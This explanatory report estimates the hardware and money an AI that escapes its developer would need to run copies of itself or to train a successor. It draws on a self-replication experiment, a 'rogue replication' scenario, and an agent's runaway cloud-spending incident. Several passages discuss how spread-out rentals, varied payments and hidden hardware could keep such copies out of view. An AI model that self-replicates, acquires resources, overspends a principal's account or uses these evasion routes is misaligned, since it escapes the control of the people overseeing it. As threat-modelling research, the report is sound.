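# Compute to run copies of an AI model and compute to train its successor in scenarios where an AI acquires resources

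## What it takes to run a model and to train one

Researchers who study risks from advanced AI call a system misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. In many of their scenarios, such a system escapes its developer's control, gets money through theft, fraud or paid work, and spends it on computing power (compute). Cloud companies rent out the necessary chips by the hour. An AI with a budget and a cloud account could use these chips to run copies of itself or to train a successor.

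An AI that acquires computing hardware can use it to run more copies of a model it already has, possibly itself, or to train a more capable successor. Both uses need the same kind of hardware, but they differ greatly in how much they need, whether the chips have to be in one place, and how likely anyone is to notice.

### Weights, tokens and chips

A language model is a file of numbers called weights, or parameters. The large models of 2026 have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Anyone who has the file and enough hardware can run the model. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are pieces about the length of a short word. Inference means running a trained model to produce output, which does not change the weights. Training means computing the weights, either from scratch (pre-training) or by changing existing ones (fine-tuning and reinforcement learning).

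Running a model and training one both use GPUs, chips that perform very many multiplications and additions in parallel. Each such operation is a FLOP, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Analysts commonly convert other chips into equivalents of Nvidia's H100. According to *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025), an H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers under ideal conditions and has 80 gigabytes (GB) of fast memory. A standard server holds eight H100s. Each chip can read data from others in the same server at 450 GB per second, but the rate drops to 50 GB per second between servers. A cluster is a set of servers joined by these slower links, which are still very fast by internet standards.

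### Counting the arithmetic

Two approximations are enough for most compute estimates. Running a model takes about 2N FLOP per token, where N is the number of parameters used to process the token. Training it takes about 6ND FLOP, where D is the number of tokens in the training data. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used both to relate a model's performance to its size, data and compute, and engineers have relied on them since.

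The factor of 2 comes from matrix multiplication, which makes up nearly all of the computation. For each token, the chip multiplies each weight by one incoming number and adds the product to a running total, so each weight takes two operations.

Training starts with the same forward pass. The training program then measures how far the model's prediction missed the actual next token, and works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error. *CWM* (2025), the technical report of a code-writing model, explains that this backward pass takes twice as much compute as the forward pass because it computes gradients for both the weights and the inputs of each layer. A gradient gives the direction and size of the change in error when a number changes slightly. The program uses the weight gradients to update the weights, and the input gradients to continue the calculation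 in the layer before. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, shows that each set of gradients takes a matrix multiplication exactly as large as the forward one. Training therefore takes six FLOP per parameter per token, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass.

An invented model makes the numbers concrete. Let it have 40 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data. Then

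- one token of output costs 2 × 40 billion = 8×10^10 FLOP;
- training costs 6 × 40 billion × 15 trillion = 3.6×10^24 FLOP.

Real models of 2026 used both more and less training compute than this. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, gives 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion tokens, which works out to nearly twice as much. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives 13 billion active parameters and 17 trillion tokens, or a little over a third as much.

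Converting FLOP into GPU-hours requires an estimate of how much useful work a chip does, because no training program keeps a GPU at its nominal peak. MaxText's *Performance metrics*, part of the documentation of an open-source training library, defines the usual measure, model FLOPs utilisation, as the operations per second that the model's mathematics requires, divided by the hardware's peak rate. At an assumed 40 percent, an H100 delivers 4×10^14 useful FLOP/s. Training the example model then takes 9 billion GPU-seconds, or about 2.5 million GPU-hours, which is 2,500 GPUs for about 42 days. The total rises to 3.3 million GPU-hours at 30 percent utilisation and falls to 2 million at 50 percent. At Erdil's assumed rental price of two dollars per H100-hour, the 2.5 million GPU-hours for one successful run would cost about five million dollars, excluding earlier experiments and failed attempts.

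The formulas 2N and 6ND underestimate the compute needed for long texts because they leave out attention, the operation in which a model compares each token with the tokens before it. How To Scale Your Model calculates that in training a large model of typical shape, attention takes as much compute as everything else only when texts reach roughly 64,000 tokens. An AI that works for hours on one task can easily pass that length, so for such work 2N is a lower bound. Developers can reduce the extra compute. GLM-5, for example, compares each token with only a selection of earlier ones, which its developers say cuts attention computation by a factor of 1.5 to 2 on long texts.

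Dividing one formula by the other shows that a training run takes as much arithmetic as producing 3D tokens, here 45 trillion. That is enough output to keep a very large number of copies at work. Why would an AI with limited compute ever prefer the training run?

Epoch AI, a research institute, uses a simple formula for the tradeoff between running a model and training one. Output is proportional to I × T^c, where I is the compute spent on running a model, T is the compute spent on training it, and c is a constant that Epoch AI puts at around 1, with substantial uncertainty. Running twice as many copies doubles the output. If c is 1, doubling the training compute also doubles the work done on the same inference chips, so doubling both quadruples the output. Epoch AI says that one kind of compute can substitute for the other only over a few orders of magnitude. The formula also assumes that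 a thousand copies do a thousand times the work of one, which is generous for any task with steps that must be done in order.

Even taken at face value, the equation implies that an AI that starts small is better off running more copies than training a successor. With ten rented GPUs, it can double I by renting ten more. To double T for the example model, it would need a from-scratch training run of 7.2×10^24 FLOP. That takes about 5 million GPU-hours, and ten GPUs supply fewer than 90,000 in a year. Training becomes worthwhile once the AI has enough inference chips to spread the cost over.

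### Memory and the smallest server instance

The number of chips an AI must rent to run even one copy of a model depends on memory as well as arithmetic. All the weights have to be in the GPUs' fast memory, although most large models of 2026 use only a small part of them for any given token. Developers call this design a mixture of experts. A router sends each token to a few of many parallel blocks, called experts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an early example, Mixtral 8x7B, in which each layer has eight experts and uses two of them for each token. The model uses about 13 billion parameters per token, but all 47 billion must be in memory because the next token may go to different experts.

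The N in the formulas therefore counts active parameters, while total parameters determine the size of the smallest server instance, which is one full set of weights loaded on enough chips to run the model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two open-weight models, one with 284 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, and one with 1.6 trillion, of which 49 billion are active. The table compares them with GLM-5 and a dense version of the example model, in which every parameter is used for every token. It assumes one byte of storage per weight.

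| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Memory for weights | H100s to hold them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example model, if dense | 40 billion | 40 billion | 40 GB | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 284 billion | 284 GB | 4 |
| GLM-5 | 40 billion | 744 billion | 744 GB | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 1.6 trillion | 1,600 GB | 20 |

GLM-5 and the dense example model need the same amount of arithmetic per token, but the dense model fits on a single GPU, while GLM-5 is too large for a server with eight. Storing GLM-5's weights at a lower precision of half a byte each reduces them to 372 GB, which fits on one H100 server with room to spare, though this may reduce the quality of its output.

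Training a model takes far more memory than running it, so a machine that can run a model may have far too little memory to train it. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* compares the two for a dense model of 13 billion parameters. Inference takes 26 GB for the weights, at two bytes each. Training might take 40 GB for the weights, 100 GB for the running statistics that guide the updates, and around 2.5 terabytes for intermediate results that the backward pass reuses.

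### Batching, and what counts as a copy

To produce a token, a GPU reads the active weights from memory and does two operations with each. The reading takes longer than the arithmetic. An H100 reads memory at 3.3 terabytes per second at best, so it can read the dense example model's 40 GB about 80 times a second, producing about 80 tokens. The arithmetic for those 80 tokens uses less than one percent of the chip's computing capacity.

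Batching uses the arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle. The server reads each block of weights once and applies it to many separate requests before reading the next. Additional requests add almost no time until the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. In Erdil's simplest case, this happens at about 300 requests for an H100 and two-byte weights. Batching helps slightly less with mixture-of-experts models, because different requests use different experts. Mixtral uses two of its eight experts for each token, so with evenly spread routing, a batch of sixteen already uses about 99 percent of them on average.

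In practice, memory often runs out first. For every text in progress, the server stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens, called the KV cache, to avoid computing them again. How To Scale Your Model calculates that for Llama 2-13B, an older model from Meta, the cache for a single text of 8,192 tokens takes up 6.7 GB, so the caches for four such texts use more memory than the model itself. Eight of Google's TPU v5e chips would have room for 16 such texts. A cache one fifth the size would make room for 64 and raise the theoretical output from 788 to about 3,760 tokens per second, which is one reason later designs have smaller caches.

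*DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) reports measurements from a single server with four older-generation AMD accelerators. The server produced 89 tokens per second with one stream of requests, 1,042 in total with 32 streams, and 1,327 with 64. Going from one stream to 64 multiplied the total output by about fifteen but slowed each stream to about 21 tokens per second.

That server was running one copy of the model if a copy is a set of weights in memory, but 64 if a copy is something that works on a task of its own. Scenarios about AI systems that spread across rented hardware often give a number of copies, and the number for the same hardware can vary widely depending on which meaning the writer has in mind. It is clearer to call the loaded weights a "server instance" and to reserve "copy" for one stream of work by a model, comparable to one worker. Erdil estimates that an efficient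 setup for DeepSeek-V3, a large model of late 2024, would be one server instance on 54 H100s that serves 247 requests at once, each at 116 tokens per second. That instance would run 247 copies, or between four and five per GPU.

A count of copies should also include their speed, because "a thousand copies" could mean copies running at 21 tokens per second or at 89, and the faster ones process about four times as many tokens in an hour.

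### Links between chips

Contiguity means placing chips together on fast links so that they can work on one job. Inference needs it only within a server instance. When a model is spread over several GPUs, they have to combine partial results several times in each layer for every token they produce, and slow links would delay each exchange. Erdil notes that once a request has reached an instance, no further communication between instances is necessary.

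Copies of a model can run in the same rack or on different continents. Copies on a joint project would send each other messages, but a copy that writes 100 tokens per second produces less than a kilobyte of text each second. The only large transfer is the initial delivery of the weights, and 744 GB takes less than two hours over a connection of one gigabit per second.

Training is different because all the chips work on the same set of weights. The program divides each batch of training text among groups of chips, and each group computes gradients from its share. Before any group can start on the next batch, the groups must average their gradients and apply the same update. Arcee's developers raised their batch size to 134 million tokens during the run. At that size, training the example model on 15 trillion tokens would take about 112,000 steps, or one every 32 seconds over the 42 days.

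If each server held the whole dense example model and sent out its gradients at two bytes per parameter, it would send 80 GB per step. The eight links of an H100 server can carry that in a fifth of a second. A connection of one gigabit per second would need more than ten minutes, twenty times as long as the step, so the GPUs would be idle for most of the run. Methods that make chips exchange less data, or exchange it less often, reduce this constraint, but ordinary training on fast links doesn't use them.

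Reinforcement learning involves both inference and training. The model first generates many attempts at a task, which is inference, and the program then updates the weights based on the results. GLM-5's developers separated the two stages so that neither has to wait for the other. With the stages separated, generation has the loose requirements of inference, while updating the weights has the strict requirements of training.

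### Scale, contiguity and visibility

Uses of compute can be compared in three ways. The first is scale, which covers the total amount, in FLOP or GPU-hours, and the number of chips in use at the same time. Both matter because the same total takes longer on fewer chips. An AI could in principle gather 2.5 million GPU-hours from 2,500 chips in six weeks, but with 100 chips it would need nearly three years, and the successor might be obsolete by then.

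Contiguity here means the size of the largest group of chips that must share fast links. For inference, this is one server instance, which uses anywhere from a single GPU to a few dozen. For the example training run, it is all 2,500 GPUs, or about 313 servers. Divisibility is how far the total can be split into separate small rentals and still do the job. A hundred server instances can be split into a hundred rentals, under different names and with different companies if need be, and if one rental lapses, the other ninety-nine keep running. The training run cannot be split at all by ordinary methods.

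Visibility is how readily a provider, a government or an outside observer can notice a use of compute and tell what it is. A cloud company knows that it has rented out a server, but it may not know whether the customer's program is answering shoppers' questions or running a copy of a stolen model. Visibility depends partly on scale and contiguity. If an AI places twenty instances with twenty providers, each provider has one small customer among many, and none of them has a record of the total. An order for 313 linked servers for six weeks would appear in full in one provider's records.

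## One copy on one or two GPUs: Palisade Research's 2026 replication experiment

The smallest case is a model that runs on a single rented machine. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities of AI systems, measured what this takes in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). The researchers told open-weight models to copy themselves to other machines in a test network, which involved breaking into targets that the researchers had deliberately made vulnerable. The model had to transfer its weights, the software that serves them and the agent program it uses to run commands, and then start a new server. A run counted as a success if the new server answered requests.

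### Hardware and success rates

The models belong to Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Each name includes the total number of parameters in billions and, for a mixture of experts, the number of active ones. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, for example, has 122 billion parameters, of which 10 billion are active. The smaller models ran on an A100, the predecessor to Nvidia's H100 data-centre GPU, with the same 80 GB of memory.

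| Model | Hardware | Rental price per hour | Runs without a refusal | Working replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | one A100 | $1–2 | 48 | 16 (33%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | one A100 | $1–2 | 31 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | one A100 | $1–2 | 25 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | two H100s | $5–8 | 47 | 9 (19%) |

These rates leave out runs in which the model refused the task. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of 124 runs, and counting refusals as failures lowers its rate from 19 to 7 percent. The rate for Qwen3.6-27B falls from 33 to 27 percent. The smaller model's lead may be chance, since its 95 percent confidence interval (about 22 to 47 percent) overlaps with the larger model's (10 to 33 percent). A machine costing a dollar or two an hour was enough, which matters more for a question about hardware than which model ranked higher.

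The larger model needed two GPUs because its weights take up about 119 GB, or roughly one byte per weight, which is too much for one H100. Two H100s have about 40 GB left over for the KV cache and everything else. Qwen3.6-27B needs 54 GB even at two bytes per weight, so it fits on one A100. Over a month of 730 hours, the A100 would cost $730 to $1,460, and the two H100s $3,650 to $5,840.

An AI that could pay for a cloud machine would not have to break into one, because a cloud customer has full control of the machine from the start. The paper's step-by-step counts give a rough estimate of how often the remaining steps succeed. Of the 28 runs in which Qwen3.6-27B gained full control of its target, 16 (57 percent) ended with a working replica. For Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the count was 9 of 30. Air and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Pan and colleagues (2025), who gave a 32-billion-parameter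 Qwen model direct access to the target. That model succeeded 70 percent of the time. Many of the failures at this stage came from transfers that timed out or agents that filled their context windows, and an AI with a rented machine could try again.

In a separate test, the researchers used four machines from three cloud companies. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with a single prompt and did not intervene again. The model copied itself to a machine in the United States, that replica copied itself to one in Finland, and the next replica copied itself to one in India, where the researchers stopped the chain. The three steps took 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. At the prices in the table, four such machines would cost between 15 and 27 dollars for that long. Transferring the model's 54 GB over a connection of one gigabit per second takes a little over seven minutes.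 The model also ran on the machine in India, which had an H100 instead of an A100.

### What the researchers supplied

The task was easier than it would be outside a laboratory. The researchers built targets with enough GPU memory and disk space, left out the defences that real systems usually have, and named the target in the prompt. They also told the models to replicate, so the success rates measure ability and don't show that a model would try this on its own.

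Air and colleagues expect the main obstacle outside the experiment to be finding reachable, vulnerable machines with suitable GPUs, because few servers on the internet have such GPUs. An AI that rents compute instead of stealing it avoids this obstacle because it can pick a GPU machine from a price list, but it needs money and an account, and the experiment didn't test whether an AI could get either.

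Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had the highest success rate in the paper, producing a working replica in 29 of 36 runs without refusals. The researchers had it install Qwen3.5-122B-A10B rather than copy itself, because customers can use Claude only over the internet, without access to its weights. The result shows that a stronger model is better at setting up a two-GPU server, but not how many GPUs Claude itself would need. Air and colleagues warn that the most capable models may need special infrastructure and substantially more hardware. Developers of closed models rarely publish their sizes, so the largest open-weight models are the best available guide to how much hardware a closed model would need.

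### Fewer bits per weight

Lower precision lets GLM-5 fit on one H100 server and can do the same for other large models. Developers have traditionally released weights at 16 bits, or two bytes, each. Quantisation compresses a model by rounding every weight to one of a smaller set of values, so that each takes up only eight or four bits. Four-bit formats usually add a scaling factor for each small block of weights, which makes up for some of the lost precision. In MXFP4, a common four-bit format, the scaling factors raise the average to 4.25 bits per weight.

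Mistral Large 3, a 675-billion-parameter model from the French developer Mistral AI, shows how much this changes. The last column of the table lists the hardware from NVIDIA's documentation page *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*. The H200 and B200 are newer chips with more memory than the H100.

| Bits per weight | Memory for weights | H100s to hold them | Hardware that NVIDIA lists |
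|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,350 GB | 17 | several linked servers |
| 8 | 675 GB | 9 | one H200 or B200 server |
| 4 | 338 GB | 5 | one H100 or A100 server |

Going from 16 bits to four lets the model run on one older server instead of a small cluster, but reduces its quality somewhat. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* recommends the 8-bit version to anyone who plans to train the model further, because it can be more precise than the 4-bit one. The *Mistral-Large-3 Instruct Usage Guide* from vLLM, a popular program for serving models, lists the 4-bit version for texts under 64,000 tokens and the 8-bit version for texts of up to 256,000. An AI that works for hours on one task could reach the 64,000-token limit.

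How much quality a model loses depends on which weights the developer compresses. *Integer-Exact Microscaling* (2026) reports that compressing all the large matrices in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a mixture-of-experts model from August 2026, to about four bits raised its prediction error by 10 to 12 percent. Compressing only the experts changed the error by less than one percent. Since the experts hold most of the weights in a large model of this design, a developer can leave everything else at higher precision and still get most of the memory saving.

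An AI would not have to do the compression itself, because people publish compressed versions of popular models. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), for example, used public 4-bit versions of DeepSeek-V3 and the one-trillion-parameter Kimi K2 to fit the available GPU memory. At 4.25 bits per weight, the larger model in Palisade's experiment would shrink to about 65 GB and fit on one H100, though with little room for the KV cache. Qwen3.6-27B would shrink to about 14 GB, which fits on a high-end consumer graphics card.

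### The largest open-weight models of late 2026

Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, is far larger than any model in the experiment. The launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), says that it has 2.8 trillion parameters and that Moonshot trained the model to work with 4-bit weights. The published version therefore already includes most of the memory savings from compression. Compressing the weights to two bits would halve the memory again, but would probably reduce quality more.

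At half a byte each, 2.8 trillion weights take up 1,400 GB. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), a cloud company's guide to running the model, lists the published file at 1,561 GB. Scaling factors account for about 90 GB of the difference, and the rest presumably comes from weights that Moonshot AI kept at higher precision.

Twenty H100s have enough memory for the file, but Hyperstack used 32. The serving software splits each layer evenly among the GPUs, so the number of GPUs has to divide both the model's 96 attention heads and its layer width of 7,168. The only such number of H100s with enough memory is 32. The server was ready eleven minutes after launch. It cost $64 an hour, or about $47,000 a month, at the spot price, a discounted rate for machines that the provider can take back at short notice. That is 32 to 64 times the price of the A100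 in Palisade's experiment.

Fewer of the newer chips are needed because each has more memory: 141 GB on an H200, 192 GB on a B200 and 288 GB on a B300. SGLang, another serving program, has a guide titled *Kimi K3* that lists 16 H200s, 16 B200s or 8 B300s as alternatives to the 32 H100s. *Kimi K3 from day zero*, by Umans, a company that serves the model to customers, explains that eight B200s are too few because their combined 1,536 GB is about 25 GB less than the weights alone require. Eight B300s have 2,304 GB. SGLang's developers have published speed measurements from a single server with eight B300s, although Thunder Compute, another cloud company, claims that the model is too large for any single server.

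That server can handle up to 101 requests at once in one of the guide's configurations, with about 9,000 tokens of text per request. One instance of Kimi K3 could therefore run about a hundred copies, or fewer if their texts are longer. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 accelerators on fast links to serve many customers efficiently, since larger groups of chips use their capacity better, but an AI that only needs to run the model can do without that efficiency.

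An AI that ran only one copy would waste most of the instance. Moonshot AI sells Kimi K3's output for $15 per million tokens. A copy that writes 100 tokens per second produces 360,000 tokens an hour, which would cost $5.40 plus charges for the text it reads. At $64 an hour, renting the hardware is cheaper only when about a dozen copies share it, or somewhat fewer counting the reading charges. But an AI that buys tokens sends all its work through a company that can read it and close the account.

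Two other large models need less hardware than Kimi K3. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Mistral Large 4 has 52 billion active parameters and that a compressed version runs on four B200s. Four B200s have 768 GB of memory, so that version must average at most about six bits per weight.

The earlier figure of 20 H100s for DeepSeek-V4-Pro assumed one byte per weight. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* describes a published file that stores the experts at four bits per weight and other parts at higher precision. If the experts hold nearly all the weights, the file is a little over 800 GB and fits in the GPU memory of one server with eight H200s.

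| Model | Total parameters | Memory for weights | A small server instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 54 GB at 16 bits | 1 A100 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122 billion | 119 GB | 2 H100s |
| Mistral Large 4, compressed | 1 trillion | under 768 GB | 4 B200s |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | a little over 800 GB | 8 H200s (calculated) |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,561 GB | 8 B300s, 16 H200s or 32 H100s |

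From the first row to the last, the parameter count grows about a hundredfold, while the number of GPUs grows from one to eight on the newest chips. The strongest models do need more hardware, as Air and colleagues say, but for open-weight models this means one expensive server or a few cheaper ones. The largest closed models may need more, and Moonshot AI says its Kimi K3 trails the best of them.

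### What one server instance requires

A single instance needs one to eight current GPUs, or up to 32 older ones for the largest model. At these prices, running it costs $1 to $64 an hour. The AI can rent the GPUs for as long as its money lasts and stop at any time, because it doesn't have to finish a long computation before the model becomes useful.

Renting one machine is usually enough to get contiguous GPUs. Contiguity is harder to get when the weights do not fit in a single server. For a model spread over several servers, vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026) requires InfiniBand, a fast link used in clusters, and Lambda, a cloud company, likewise puts its two servers in one cluster with fast links. An AI could not run an instance of Kimi K3 on 32 H100s rented one at a time from different companies. Compression and newer chips help because they let large models fit in one machine, which already has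 fast links.

Air and colleagues list several signs that could alert a defender to a model copying itself, including large file transfers, unusual GPU use and new serving processes. They add that companies working with AI routinely move large models and run GPU servers. On a rented machine there is also no break-in to discover, and the owner expects the customer to install software and use the GPUs. Even an instance of Kimi K3 looks like ordinary customer activity, since Hyperstack and Lambda want customers to run one and publish instructions for doing so. A provider may have ways to learn more about a customer, but the size of the rental gives it little reason to look.

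## A growing number of copies on rented hardware: the Rogue Replication Timeline

An AI that can pay for one server instance can buy more the same way. Alvin Ånestrand, who writes the blog Forecasting AI Futures, explored where this might lead in *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025). The story branches from *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, develops increasingly capable models called Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on. Ånestrand adds "rogue AIs", which copy themselves from server to server without human oversight.

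### From a first wave to a million

In the Rogue Replication Timeline, the first wave of rogue AIs comes in mid-2026, after a developer releases the weights of a model that can replicate itself over the cloud. Some people run it with too few safeguards. Others launch it on purpose, with some starting cryptocurrency and instructions to copy itself. The AIs earn money, often illegally, and spend most of it on more compute. About 100,000 instances are running by November 2026, about 1 million in early 2027 and 1.7 million by mid-2027.

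About 70 percent of the 2026 population only earns money. According to Ånestrand, this group is the largest because many members start with funds from the people who launched them, and because an AI that pursues only income multiplies more efficiently. Another 20 percent conduct cyberwarfare and start with state resources. The remaining 10 percent have other goals, including destruction (3 percent of the total). The 100,000 instances are therefore many actors with separate budgets.

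Going from 100,000 copies to 1 million takes a little over three doublings, or one every six to seven weeks if the count reaches 1 million in April. After that, growth slows. Ånestrand calls the point where bottlenecks make further growth difficult "saturation", and estimates it in a supporting analysis, the "Rogue AI Count Forecast". A reader commented that the scenario underestimates how far rogue AIs would build up groups of human followers. Ånestrand replied that he had first expected larger effects, but that Agent-2 is too large a model for more than "a few million instances at most".

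These numbers can be roughly checked against AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which projects that the world's stock of AI chips will grow 2.25-fold a year and reach the equivalent of 100 million H100s by the end of 2027. That implies about 44 million at the end of 2026. The table assumes that each rogue AI rents its own server instance with two H100s for $5 to $8 an hour, the price Air and colleagues give.

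| Instances | H100s | Share of the forecast stock | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.005% | $44–70 million |
| 100,000 | 200,000 | 0.5% | $4.4–7 billion |
| 1 million | 2 million | 4.5% | $44–70 billion |

Larger models take up more of the stock. At 32 H100s per instance, as in Hyperstack's setup for Kimi K3, 100,000 instances would take up 7 percent of it and a million would take up more than 70 percent. As Ånestrand says, model size limits the population, and the limit is low if every rogue AI needs its own set of weights.

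Each copy may not need its own server. It is unclear whether an "instance" in the scenario is a server or a stream of work, and many copies can share a server. The four-chip AMD server described earlier ran 64 streams at once. At that ratio, 100,000 copies would need only about 1,600 servers. Depending on what an instance is, the rent for 100,000 of them could be several billion dollars a year or around a hundred million.

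### What an instance must earn

A two-GPU instance must earn $5 to $8 for every hour it runs to cover its costs, which comes to $120 to $192 a day, or $44,000 to $70,000 a year. If it has paying work only a quarter of the time, it must earn $20 to $32 per working hour. A model that fits on one A100 needs to earn only $24 to $48 a day. If 20 copies share the two-GPU machine, each must earn $6 to $10 a day.

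To multiply, an instance has to earn more than its rent, because a new instance costs money before it brings any in. If a new instance takes two weeks to find its first income, its rent for that time is $1,680 to $2,690. An instance that earns twice its own rent can pay for one launch every two weeks. If every new instance does as well, the population doubles every two weeks, far faster than the growth Ånestrand describes for early 2027. But later instances would probably do worse than the first, since they would be competing for the same odd jobs and victims.

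This process doesn't require a large purchase, because a thousand instances can run on a thousand separate orders of two GPUs each, spread over months and dozens of companies. If providers close 300 of the accounts, the other 700 keep working and can pay for replacements. A population that would otherwise grow by half each month keeps growing unless shutdowns remove at least a third of it each month.

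The calculation assumes that instances fail independently. If rogue AIs run the same model, pay from linked cryptocurrency wallets and use the same trick to open accounts, one check could catch them all. Splitting the hardware among many providers gives little protection unless the AIs also vary how they pay and identify themselves, and that takes effort they could otherwise use to earn money.

### Many chips, but not in one place

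In the 2026 part of the scenario, rogue AIs can improve themselves only by fine-tuning their existing model or by writing better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions. Some join online communities that work on AI development. When the public worries about self-improvement, experts in the story reply that the AIs lack the computing power for meaningful advances.

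That reply looks doubtful if we count only total GPU-hours. A thousand two-GPU instances have 2,000 H100s, enough to supply the 2.5 million GPU-hours for the example training run in 52 days. A hundred thousand instances could supply them in half a day. But these GPUs are spread in pairs across different data centres rather than housed together.

Even with better links, the run would be a poor investment for these AIs. A thousand instances would earn nothing for 52 days and still owe $6 million to $10 million in rent. The resulting model would have used about half the training compute of GLM-5, which anyone can download for free. To gain anything from training, the AIs would need a better model than the ones well-funded companies give away, which would take much more compute than the example run. The AIs are also separate actors, and one that pays its income to the person who launched it has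 little reason to join.

The scenario's rogue population gets a better model in early 2027 without training it. China steals Agent-2, both superpowers deploy it for cyberwarfare, and its weights soon reach the black market. Instances of Agent-2 then replace most of the earlier rogue AIs. OpenBrain did the expensive training, so the rogue population needs only enough hardware to run the model. In a comment on another scenario question, Ånestrand expected rogue AIs to stay a few months behind the frontier, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about that much.

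Only Agent-4, which escapes from OpenBrain in October 2027, starts to develop a successor. While planning this part of the story, Ånestrand compared earlier fiction about escaped AIs in *What if Agent 4 breaks out*. In *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*, the AI continues to improve mainly inside the company that built it, so its escaped instances don't have to find compute. In *It Looks Like You're Trying to Take Over the World*, the AI pays for compute with the proceeds of a cryptocurrency scheme and breaks into a billion devices, then trains itself across them. In both stories, the AI has far more training compute than a collection of small rentals could provide.

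### The scenario's dates and the events of 2026

Mid-2026 has passed, and the scenario reaches 100,000 instances in November. By early October 2026 there were no public reports of self-replicating AIs in anything like these numbers. A few could be running unnoticed, since a single instance looks like any other customer, but 100,000 would be much harder to miss. In the scenario, the public panics briefly and governments assemble teams to hunt the AIs down well before the count gets that high.

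One of the scenario's preconditions is an open-weight model that can copy itself, and Air and colleagues' experiment partly met it in a test network. The growth in copies also depends on AIs being able to open accounts and earn enough to pay for rented hardware, which the experiment did not test.

An incident in May 2026 involved a smaller part of the process, ordering servers. An account called JertLinc3522, which presented itself as an AI agent, asked the administrators of DN42, a hobby network run by volunteers, to register it so that it could index the network. The main account of what followed is Lan Tian's blog post *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026). The agent had access to its operator's account with AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* that the agent planned to scan DN42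 at 20 gigabits per second and ordered five servers with 48 virtual processors each. A server for $5 to $10 a month could have done the job.

Most of the bill came from the agent's faulty error handling. Whenever a deployment failed, the agent submitted the same template again, and each attempt started duplicate servers and load balancers. Nobody had set a spending limit or required a human to approve orders. After about a day the charges had reached $6,531.30, which AWS later reduced to $1,894.

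On the blog of the software company Waxell, Logan Kelly quotes the operator's note on the agent's proposal to DN42: "i have stopped the agent, the cost too high and much charges on card". The amount and a request for donations followed in an email to the network's mailing list. Kelly points out that the story comes from Lan Tian's write-up and the operator's statements, which outsiders cannot check. Cross identifies Lan Tian as the operator, but in Kelly's account Lan Tian runs part of the DN42 network and the agent belonged to somebody else. The title of the blog post also fits Kelly's account.

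The agent spent about $272 an hour, enough to rent between 34 and 54 two-H100 instances for the same day. So an agent with access to a cloud account can order hardware on the scale of a small population of copies without anyone's approval. The case is weaker evidence that an AI could keep such a population running. The servers had no GPUs, and a person had already opened the account and was billed for the servers on their own card. The agent earned nothing, and its spending ended when the operator saw the charges. If an AI paid with stolen cards, each cardholder could likewise notice the charges and stop them.

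The agent was also easy to notice, because of its behaviour rather than its hardware. DN42's members saw the traffic from its scans, and it had opened requests in their registry and joined their chat channels. They tried without success to distract it and use up its context window, and they had no control over the account that paid for it.

### How far could such a population grow?

AI safety researchers disagree about how hard it would be to stop AIs running on rented hardware. Those who expect it to be hard point to the many GPUs, from gaming cards to H100s, that nobody tracks, and say that many sellers ask for little or no identification. If cloud companies became stricter, an AI could recruit people to buy cards in shops or set up a fake start-up to order them. It could place the hardware with data-centre operators who ask few questions, or in ordinary office buildings, since a machine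 that only runs a model doesn't use much power. These researchers argue that dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with its own security, would be as hard to eliminate as insurgent groups and hacker networks have been.

Large models may not rule this out either. A model too big for one server can run on several if each holds a different block of layers and passes its results to the next. With a layer width of 32,768 numbers at one byte each, over four times that of Kimi K3, each token requires sending about 33 kilobytes between servers. An ordinary data-centre connection of one gigabyte per second could carry 30,000 tokens per second. Each copy would be slower, and the serving software would have to support this setup, but the AI could use several eight-GPU servers instead of a cluster with special links.

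The researchers on the other side accept that it would be difficult to stop the crimes that bring in the money, but they think it would be relatively easy to stop the payments for compute. They also argue that the more copies are at work, the more traces they leave, and the easier they are to find and shut down. To stay relevant, rogue AIs would have to improve as fast as the leading companies' models with a tiny fraction of the compute.

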